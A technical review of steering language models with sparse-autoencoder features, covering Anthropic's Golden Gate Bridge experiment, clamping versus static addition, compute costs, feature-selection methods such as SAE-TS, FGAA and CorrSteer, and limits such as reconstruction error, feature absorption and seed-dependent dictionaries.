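Even when the error cancels, an edit disturbs other features whose decoder vectors overlap with the chosen feature's, as superposition predicts. In the two-dimensional example, adding 5 units of $d_1=(1,0)$ moves the activation from $(7,4)$ to $(12,4)$, which raises its projection on $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$ from 7.4 to 10.4. The increase of 3 is the edit's strength, 5, times the overlap between the two vectors, 0.6. If a later layer measures the second concept along $d_2$, it will measure that concept as 3 units stronger, although the edit was meant to change only the first.

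The encoder vector $(0,1.25)$ would still give 5 for the second feature, because its dot product with $d_1$ is zero. With two features in two dimensions, an encoder can correct for the overlap completely. An SAE has more features than the activation has dimensions, so its encoder vectors can't each have a zero dot product with every decoder vector except their own. The function $\sigma$ can set small disturbances to zero, but the model's own layers don't use the SAE's encoder and may not suppress the same ones.

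Overlap also changes the size of an edit that combines several features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds unit-length decoder vectors from a set of features, all with the same coefficient. If three such vectors are at right angles, their sum has length $\sqrt3$, about 1.73. The measured length was 1.724 for a set of features in a Gemma model, so these vectors were almost exactly at right angles. It was 1.91 for a set in a Qwen model, whose vectors overlap. A coefficient of −500 therefore moved the Qwen activations by about 955 units, nearly as far as steering a single feature at −1,000. Comparing the coefficients alone would make the joint edit look half as strong as the single-feature edit.

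### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Feature steering became widely known through Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time. Eight months earlier, the company's researchers had used SAEs to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

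To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. For one feature in the largest SAE, almost all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was also active on descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Korean, Russian and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

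This experiment demonstrated steering and also tested the interpretation of the feature. The researchers had interpreted the feature from texts where it was active, then clamped it in conversations where it was otherwise inactive. If the feature had merely coincided with mentions of the bridge and had no role in the model's computation, clamping it should not have made the model talk about bridges.

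Anthropic then put a version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The company said it had neither instructed the model to play a part nor trained it on new data.

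Clamping other features changed the model's answers to programming questions. One feature was active on many kinds of mistakes in code, from misspelt variables to division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. When it was clamped to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum and showed the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

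Templeton and colleagues usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. The encoder never produces a negative value, but the decoder can still use one by subtracting a multiple of the feature's vector. They found that interesting effects typically required values outside the range the feature reaches by itself. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

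These multiples do not carry over to other models. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) attempted a similar demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B and an Eiffel Tower feature. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77, so five to ten times the maximum would be roughly 25 to 50, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The best strength was 8.5, or about 1.8 times the maximum.

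Templeton and colleagues also informally compared feature steering with simpler vectors. They chose seven concepts for which feature steering had worked and one or two examples had been enough to find the feature, then computed difference-in-means vectors from the same examples. The vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features steered the model usefully.

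The comparison is biased towards the features because the researchers selected cases where feature steering worked, adjusted the strengths by hand and gave the other method very few examples. They say that vectors computed without an SAE may work as well or better with more data. They think features are valuable mainly because an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

SAEs can also help improve an existing steering vector. Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, decomposed steering vectors for GPT-2 XL into features. For anger, a single feature gave a better trade-off than the original vector. For weddings, the results were mixed, and the SAE's reconstruction of the vector steered slightly worse than the vector itself.

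### Much feature steering is static

*Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024), a journalist's account of this research, describes Golden Gate Claude as the result of adding a feature vector to the model's representation of every word. The research paper describes clamping, but the difference is small. Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum raises it by ten times the maximum where it is inactive and by nine times where it is fully active, so the change at every token is within a tenth of what addition would give. More generally, clamping to $m$ times the maximum raises the feature by between $m-1$ and $m$ times the maximum, so stronger clamps are closer to static steering.

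Some researchers drop the dependence on the reading altogether. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, steer a model towards or away from personality traits such as extraversion. They describe their edit as a simplified form of Anthropic's. Their steering vector is

$$v = \alpha\,\phi_f\,d_f ,$$

where $\phi_f$ is the highest activation of the feature observed during training and $\alpha$ is a coefficient, which they varied between −5 and 5. Every factor is known before generation starts, so they compute the vector once, store it and add it to the residual stream. The SAE doesn't run while the model writes. It has supplied the direction and the unit in which to measure the strength, but the steering is static.

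"SAE steering" often means adding a multiple of a decoder vector, which is how *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) defines it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* adds its vectors at every token of the prompt and answer. In the AxBench steering benchmark, Wu and colleagues also obtained their main SAE results by addition. Comparing this kind of steering with a constant difference-in-means vector therefore tests only the choice of direction.

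However, a constant vector has a larger relative effect on tokens with shorter activations, so a strength that is moderate in the prompt can be severe in the generated text. In the Qwen model, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found an average activation length of 1,577 in the prompt but only about 840 in the generated text. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to a prompt activation of average length would make it about 18% longer. In the generated text, a vector of that length made the activations 57% longer.

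Studies comparing clamping with addition have reached conflicting results. Wu and colleagues found that clamping was worse on average in Gemma 2, although it improved markedly from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion-parameter one. Louapre, however, found that clamping the Eiffel Tower feature produced more references to the tower than addition did at the same value of 8.5, with no loss of fluency. He tested only one concept in one model, and suggests that differences in model or concept may explain the disagreement.

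The formula for clamping narrows down the possible explanations. An encoder reading is never negative, so clamping to 8.5 never pushes harder than adding 8.5. The two edits differ only where the feature is already active, and the Eiffel Tower feature is active at about one token in 14,000 in ordinary text. It will be active more often in steered text, because the model keeps mentioning the tower. Clamping pushes less than adding at those tokens, which fits Louapre's suggestion that it prevents the activation from going too high. His other suggestion is that clamping overcomes features that suppress the tower. Within the edited layer, that could happen only if the clamp acted on a quantity that can fall below zero, such as the activation's projection on the decoder vector, rather than on the encoder reading.

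Wu and colleagues also tried clamping the feature only when its reading is below the target. With a target of 10, this adds 10 units to a reading of 0, 6 to a reading of 4, and nothing to a reading of 12. The change made no significant difference to their results. This is expected when the target is at or above the feature's usual maximum, because readings rarely exceed the target.

### What the edits cost to run

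Adding a stored decoder vector takes no more computation than any other static steering. Clamping also requires computing the feature's activation at every token. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this takes one dot product with $e_f$ and a comparison with zero or the threshold, and the other features can be ignored. In Llama 3.1 70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers, the dot product needs 8,192 multiplications. A forward pass, the computation of one decoding step, needs about one multiplication per weight, or 70 billion, so the extra computation for clamping one feature is negligible.

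A TopK SAE is more expensive, because a feature's reading depends on whether it is among the $k$ largest. The program therefore has to compute $u_i$ for every feature, even to clamp just one. The cost grows with the size of the dictionary. These are estimates for a TopK SAE at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B:

| Features in the SAE | Encoder multiplications per token | Compared with a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
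| 65,536 | 0.54 billion | 0.8% |
| About 1 million | 8.6 billion | 12% |
| About 34 million | 275 billion | 3.9 times as many |

The two larger sizes match the smallest and largest SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Those SAEs used ReLU, so clamping a feature would not require the full encoder. The estimates count multiplications and leave out the sorting, the attention computation and the time to fetch weights from memory. Memory is also a constraint, since at two bytes per weight the encoder with 65,536 features takes up about 1.1 gigabytes and the one with 34 million features takes up about 550, compared with 140 for the language model.

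Replacing the activation with its reconstruction requires every feature's reading in any SAE variant, because each active feature contributes to the result. Decoding uses less compute than encoding, since the decoder only adds up the vectors of the active features. Decoding 300 active features takes about 2.5 million multiplications. Scaling all the active features, as in *Beyond Interpretability*, also needs the full encoder.

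A model of this size usually runs on several graphics processors that divide the work within each layer. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built steering into such a system. They used fixed vectors, without an SAE, on Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, running on four processors. Their program adds the vector during the ordinary forward pass, so it can keep using the key-value cache and doesn't process any token twice. They report that the models' answers shifted steadily as they raised the steering strength, and that steering did not slow generation.

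The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence that steering works in this setting. The paper's headline speed-up of up to 41 times comes from comparing two ways of running the logit lens, which translates each layer's activations into next-token predictions. It does not measure the speed of steering. The caption of the table comparing speeds across models still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results, so those figures need confirmation.

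A fixed vector suits such a system because each processor can store the part it needs. A clamp requires some communication if the processors hold different parts of the activation, because each computes only its share of the dot product and they must add up the shares before any of them can apply the edit. For one ReLU or JumpReLU feature, the processors exchange a single number per token, but the exchange delays every decoding step. With a TopK SAE, they must also divide the encoder between them and jointly determine which features are among the $k$ largest.

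## Choosing which features to steer

Each of these edits acts on a feature, and a dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features. Researchers usually look for one whose strongest activations come from texts about the wanted concept, or automate the choice, as Jørgensen and Hansen do with a supervised labelling pipeline. Even if a feature detects a concept well, steering with it may still fail to make the model express that concept.

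### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature's encoder vector determines when the feature is active, but steering adds its decoder vector, whose effect on the text depends on how later layers process it. The SAE's training loss does not take into account the tokens the model goes on to write.

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on the names of months, but only after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder vector made the model write the digits of years, which makes sense because the model predicts the next token and a year often follows a day and a month. Another feature is active on the word "say", and steering with it increased the activity of a feature for "hello".

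Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it writes. They define a score for each role, and both scores use the logit lens. Here, the logit lens applies the model's final matrix directly to the feature's decoder vector to give every token in the vocabulary a value. The 20 tokens with the highest values form the feature's list $L$.

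For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction that appear in the list:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's reading by 10 times the highest reading of any feature. Let $r$ be the rank and $p$ the probability of the listed token that the model now ranks highest, and let $|V|$ be the size of the vocabulary. They compute

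$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}} .$$

The rank hardly affects the output score in practice. At most 100 tokens can each have a probability of 1% or more, so any token with at least that probability ranks in the top 100. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is then at least 0.9996, and the output score almost equals the increase in probability of the most likely listed token.

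One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82, for variants of the word "primary", and an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with this feature made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, for variants of "hair". When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

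Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both.

A low output score does not prove that a feature can't steer. The logit lens skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it misses effects those layers produce. The month feature would score poorly if its list contained only months, even if steering with it reliably made the model write years. The score also works better for concepts with characteristic words than for concepts such as formality, which affect the whole text. These limits matter most in the middle layers, where fixed vectors often work best.

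### What filtering by output score gains

Arad and colleagues first counted how many listed tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. However, the score and the test use the same list of tokens, so a feature that does well on one is likely to do well on the other.

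AxBench is a more independent test. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. When Arad and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the mean AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

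These are improvements of 1.9 and 1.2 times. Arad and colleagues' headline figure of two to three times comes from comparing the filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Their own unfiltered scores were already higher than those, possibly because they used different instructions or because the automatic ratings are unstable. They also say that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, and the filtered features reach 87% of that score.

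Filtering also removes concepts from the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with only one feature at each layer. The filtered SAE score covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all of them. The output score can identify features that are unlikely to work, but it does not supply a better feature for the same concept.

### Interpretability as a guide to steering

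Interpretability would be a convenient guide to choosing an SAE if features that people can describe clearly were also easier to steer with. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* on 90 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs covered five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and each had about 16,000 features. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from example texts and then predict which other texts would activate it. The score was the share of correct predictions. To measure steering, they applied the AxBench ratings to 100 random features from each SAE.

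They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$. This coefficient is 1 if the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair, −1 if it steers worse in every pair, and 0 if neither outcome is more common. Over all 90 SAEs it was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The association was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries:

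| Active features per token (approximate) | Kendall's $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the value for 50 active features differs clearly from zero. The data support a link in very sparse dictionaries that weakens as more features become active, but they do not show that the link reverses. The experiment also compared averages for whole dictionaries, so it did not test whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE steers better, which a researcher choosing between them needs to know.

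Wang and colleagues also propose another way to select features, which measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence. For the $k$ likeliest next tokens, they compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

before and after amplifying the feature, and prefer features with the largest change in either direction. In the three models, this raised the average steering score from 0.133, 0.171 and 0.142 to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. Selecting by output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255. The output score thus improved steering by 1.7 to 1.8 times in SAEs that Arad and colleagues had not used, which is useful independent support for it.

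Wang and colleagues report that the confidence measure outperforms the output score by 52.52%, but these averages give about 30%. Part of the advantage may come from selection, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. One weakness of the measure is that it registers any large change in confidence, including one that makes the model repeat a single token.

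After this selection, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage improvement in steering was −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. But percentage improvement depends on the starting score, and an SAE that steered well before selection has less room to improve. Interpretable SAEs may therefore still steer better than others after selection.

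### Building a vector for its effects

Chalnev and colleagues' method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), goes beyond sorting features by their effects and constructs a new vector to produce a chosen effect. To measure a steering vector's effects, they add it at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, generate 32-token texts, and run these texts through the model again to get the SAE readings at layer 12. The effect on each feature is its average reading on these texts minus its average on unsteered texts, which gives a list $y$ of 16,384 effects.

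They measured these effects for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE. Each vector had the strength that raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. They then fitted a linear map that predicts the effects of any steering vector $x$:

$$\hat y = xM + b .$$

To target feature $j$, they use the corresponding column $M_j$ of the matrix:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|} .$$

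The first term is the unit vector with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$. The constant $b$ contains the effects that the map predicts for every steering vector, mainly on features that are active on many kinds of text. The second term removes the direction associated with those general effects.

SAE-TS builds its steering vector from the column $M_j$ and does not invert the map $M$. Using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to find a vector that changes only feature $j$ gave an average score of 0.120 on nine steering tasks, against 0.360 for SAE-TS. Chalnev and colleagues think the simpler formula works because of how the strengths were chosen. A vector that disturbs many features reaches the permitted loss at a low strength, so its recorded effect on any one feature is small. The column $M_j$ therefore already favours directions with few side effects.

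Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA) uses the same map but chooses several target features automatically. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, start from short lists of sentences with and without the behaviour, such as ten expressions of love and ten of hate or indifference. They average the SAE readings for each list and subtract one average from the other. They discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, and features that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. They keep the few largest positive differences as a target $t$, and compute

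$$v = \frac{Mt}{\|Mt\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|} .$$

If $t$ contains only one feature, this is the SAE-TS vector. Soo and colleagues compared the methods on nine goals, including anger, weddings and writing in French. For each vector they generated 100 continuations of "I think". GPT-4o mini rated behaviour and coherence, and they rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. These are the averages at the best strength for each goal:

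| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in activations | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Decoder vector of one feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

All four vectors are static, so the differences in their scores come from direction alone. The most informative comparison is between SAE-TS and the plain decoder vector, because both target the same feature. For London in the smaller model, the decoder vector scored 0.004 and SAE-TS scored 0.557. The dictionary contained a feature that detected London, but that feature's decoder vector was almost useless for making the model write about the city.

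The advantage of FGAA is less certain. Soo and colleagues chose the number of target features, between one and eight, separately for each of the nine test goals, which gave FGAA a setting the other methods did not have. FGAA scored highest on eight goals in the smaller model but only four in the larger one, where the mean difference was best on three. Both SAE methods also need a map trained separately for each model and layer.

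### Choosing features from correct answers

SAE-TS and FGAA require a concept or example sentences, while CorrSteer (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) requires a task with answers that can be marked right or wrong. The model answers up to 4,000 questions, and the method records each feature's highest activation over the tokens the model writes. It then correlates these values with whether the answers were correct. Cho and colleagues exclude activations from the prompt because those reflect how the model processes the question, whereas steering is meant to change the answer.

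CorrSteer sets the strength of each selected feature to its average activation on correct answers. It multiplies each feature's decoder vector by this strength and adds the result from the last prompt token onwards. One version uses a single feature, another uses the best feature from each layer, and a third keeps only those per-layer features that improve results on validation questions. CorrSteer is a "generation-time" method because it selects features using generated tokens, but the vectors do not change while the model writes.

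Cho and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, the version with one feature per layer raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 52.2% to 55.5%. Refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 54.4% to 40.3% and varied greatly between runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that multi-step reasoning needs different steering at different steps.

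Fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy on MMLU as CorrSteer, 55.8%, but changed many more answers. Of the answers that changed between right and wrong, 41% became wrong after fine-tuning, compared with 21% after CorrSteer. The gain in refusals had a clearer drawback. In one run, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46.4% to 60.4%, but refusals of safe requests also rose, from 2.4% to 21.9%.

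Much of the MMLU gain may come from the format of the answers. In one run, CorrSteer raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, but forcing the unsteered model to answer with A, B, C or D raised it to 55.4%, about three quarters of the same gain. Cho and colleagues removed the features with labels related to formatting and kept 89% of the average gain, which they take as evidence against this explanation. But a feature labelled "medical" can also make a valid answer letter more likely, so removing features by label does not rule the explanation out.

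The control experiments by Cho and colleagues also do not show that CorrSteer's selection found features related to knowledge. Random features gave 6.3% accuracy on MMLU, and features selected with shuffled correctness labels gave 6.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these scores are far below chance, although Cho and colleagues describe them as close to it. The control vectors must have stopped the model from giving valid answers most of the time, which shows only that a bad selection can be very harmful.

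### Adding neighbouring features

CorrSteer and several other methods rank features one at a time. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) argue in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that this misses useful features because of feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features. Some of these features may rank high and others low, even if they steer equally well.

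One method for selecting $k$ features starts with examples of wanted and unwanted outputs and ranks the features by an existing measure, such as the difference in mean activation between the two sets. It goes down the ranking, selecting each feature as a core feature along with its neighbours, the features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. It draws neighbours only from a pool somewhat larger than the top $k$, and stops when it has $k$ features in total. It then multiplies each neighbour's strength by its similarity to the closest core feature, so weaker matches contribute less.

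Liu and colleagues added this step to four ranking methods and tested them on reducing toxic language, changing sentiment and handling prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. The success rate rose most on toxicity in Llama 2 7B, from 80.8% to 85.3%, with features ranked by mean difference. With the same ranking in Gemma 2 2B, the rate barely changed, from 73.77% to 73.79%. In Gemma 3 12B, the step improved results in eleven of twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

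The best evidence that similarity matters comes from an experiment that replaced the neighbours with random features from the same pool. On toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the success rate from 70.2% to 67.0%. However, the unmodified method scored 68.6% in that experiment and 73.8% in the main results for the same task and model. A separate test of weighting by similarity lists baseline figures that match those for a different task in Llama 2 7B. The method seems to help a little, but these discrepancies make it hard to say how much each part contributes.

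### Optimising the sparse code

An optimiser can also choose the features. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) train a separate SAE for each attention head's queries. They edit queries because doing so affects which earlier tokens the model attends to without directly overwriting the residual stream.

They begin with example responses for each class of behaviour, and average the SAE readings to obtain a prototype $c_k$ for each class. The model first writes an ordinary response, which they encode as a list of readings $z$. They define the probability of class $k$ as

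$$P_k(z) = \frac{\exp(-\|z-c_k\|^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|z-c_j\|^2)}$$

and change $z$ in small steps that raise the probability of the target class $T$. When the steps become small enough, they decode the result, put it in place of the original queries and let the model continue.

The direction of each step is simpler than the procedure suggests. Differentiating the logarithm of $P_T$ gives

$$\nabla_z \log P_T = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P_k\,c_k\Big).$$

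With two classes, this equals $2(1-P_T)(c_T-c_{\mathrm{other}})$. The direction is always the difference between the two class means, and only the distance depends on the response. With three or more classes, the direction also depends on the response, because it combines several such differences.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas tested the method on three open models, from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with a task that asks for a short, safe or long path through a grid with walls. The task is hard for these models. Even with worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen model succeeded on only 29.3% of requests for short paths, 3.7% for safe ones and 3.2% for long ones. They also steered the complexity of educational feedback and the truthfulness of answers. They report that their method matched or exceeded prompting and static sparse steering across these tests.

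In one measurement, editing the residual stream at layer 17 changed later activations 10 to 100 times as much as editing the queries. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from intervening on the queries and would not carry over to an SAE on the residual stream.

### Whether a combined vector is still interpretable

The labels of the selected features often match the target behaviour poorly, although several of these papers present the combined vector as interpretable because a researcher can read those labels. Soo and colleagues list the features that FGAA selects for praise in Gemma 2 2B. Sentence openings come first and positive feedback second, and mathematical notation has a larger weight than good wishes. For conspiracy theories in Gemma 2 9B, a feature for the word "the" has a larger weight than one for political and economic power struggles.

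Neighbouring features can be even harder to explain. To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues' method selected a feature for medical test results and added a neighbouring feature for punctuation marks. The cosine similarity between their decoder vectors was 0.44, while a feature for anger and its neighbour for profanity had a similarity of only 0.20. Features with similar decoder vectors evidently don't always have similar meanings, or at least similar labels.

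Relevant labels are not enough to choose features, because they usually describe what activates a feature rather than what steering it does to the output. For example, steering a feature labeled "months" can produce years. Some selected features may also contribute nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, CorrSteer's validation step kept 27 of 31 selected features for HarmBench but only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Anyone who explained the MMLU-Pro results from the full list would have relied on 26 features that the validation results did not support.

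With FGAA, the list of selected features does not exactly describe the steering vector, because the method passes those features through the map and subtracts the general effects rather than summing their decoder vectors. Encoding the final vector with the SAE would not recover the list. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that decomposing vectors this way can mislead, and notes that removing seemingly irrelevant features from a decomposition has sometimes improved steering.

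Part of the problem is that SAE readings can't be negative. With the earlier decoder vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and encoder vectors $(1,-0.75)$ and $(0,1.25)$, a steering vector that adds 4 units of the first feature and subtracts 5 of the second is $(1,-4)$. The encoder computes 4 and −5, then sets −5 to zero. The decomposition therefore omits the subtracted feature, even though the vector changes it more than the added one.

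Measuring effects on generated text, as Chalnev and colleagues do, gives a more reliable description of what a steering vector does than listing the features used to build it. When they steered with a wedding feature, the two largest increases were in features for wedding invitations and marriage. The third largest was in a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 48% of tokens, so even this description is incomplete. The same measurement works for any steering vector, including difference-in-means vectors, which are built without an SAE.

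## Errors and gaps in sparse autoencoders

A selection method can only choose among the features an SAE has learned. Some steering failures come from the SAE itself, which may reconstruct an activation incompletely, split a concept awkwardly across features, or have no feature for the concept.

### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

Clamping adds the reconstruction error back unchanged. This preserves the rest of the activation, but it also preserves any part of the target concept that is in the error. Suppose an activation contains 4 units of a concept along a feature's decoder vector, but the feature's reading is only 3. The fourth unit is in the error, so clamping the feature to zero removes 3 units and leaves 1. ReLU SAEs are prone to this because their sparsity penalty pulls readings down.

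The missing unit matters little when amplifying the concept, because a higher strength makes up for it. It is a bigger problem when removing the concept, because some of the concept can remain wherever it occurs. Directional ablation would remove all 4 units, but it would also remove anything that other concepts contribute along the same direction.

Reconstruction error also weakens steering vectors rebuilt from SAE features. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, by Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, describes an earlier experiment with task vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. The rebuilt vectors performed significantly worse than the originals, which the experimenters attributed to high reconstruction error.

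Training SAEs on more data would probably not reduce their error much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They replaced the language model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted the next token. The results for SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens were generally very close to those for 500 million, and the results for 5 million were only modestly worse. Most of the error that remains at 500 million tokens must have other causes, such as the size of the dictionary or the limit on active features.

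### Split and absorbed concepts

An SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still divide it into features that are inconvenient for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two forms of this problem that earlier researchers found. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature of a smaller SAE with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a general feature such as "starts with the letter L" is inactive on a word such as "lion" because a more specific feature for that word takes its place.

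A small example shows why training favours absorption. Suppose "starts with L" has the direction $(1,0)$ and "lion" has the direction $(0,1)$, so the activation is $(1,0)$ at "lamp" and $(1,1)$ at "lion". An SAE with one feature for each concept activates both at "lion", each with a reading of 1. Another SAE could give its lion feature the decoder vector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which represents both concepts with a single reading of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. With encoder vectors $(1,-1)$ for "starts with L" and $(0,\sqrt2)$ for "lion", this SAE also reconstructs both tokens perfectly. It has fewer active features and a smaller sum of readings at "lion", so both common sparsity penalties are lower.

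In the second SAE, edits to the "starts with L" feature give the wrong result on "lion". The table shows how many units of the concept the activation contains after each edit.

| Edit to the "starts with L" feature | At "lamp" | At "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 6 |

Clamping to zero has no effect at "lion" because the feature's activation there is already zero. A gate that opens when the feature is active would also stay closed. Suppressing a general feature for insults could similarly miss particular insults that have their own features.

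When a concept is split across several features, those features need to be steered together, as Liu and colleagues' neighbour method is designed to do. Absorption is harder to correct. The lion feature's decoder vector mixes the concept of lions with that of words beginning with L, so adding it to make a model write about lions also makes words beginning with L more likely.

More training data does not reliably prevent absorption either. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on less data often showed less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens.

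### Different seeds, different features

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed, using the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Features have no natural order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of one SAE one-to-one with those of the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

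The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and earlier researchers had found over 90% overlap between smaller ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so an SAE can lack a feature for a concept that another SAE finds. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of this feature scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters within longer words.

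Training more SAEs recovers some missing features, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in the other eight. Researchers are therefore less likely to be able to list every feature of a model and check, for example, that none would lead it to lie. A researcher who finds no feature for a concept also cannot conclude that the model lacks it, and a difference-in-means vector might still steer the model towards that concept.

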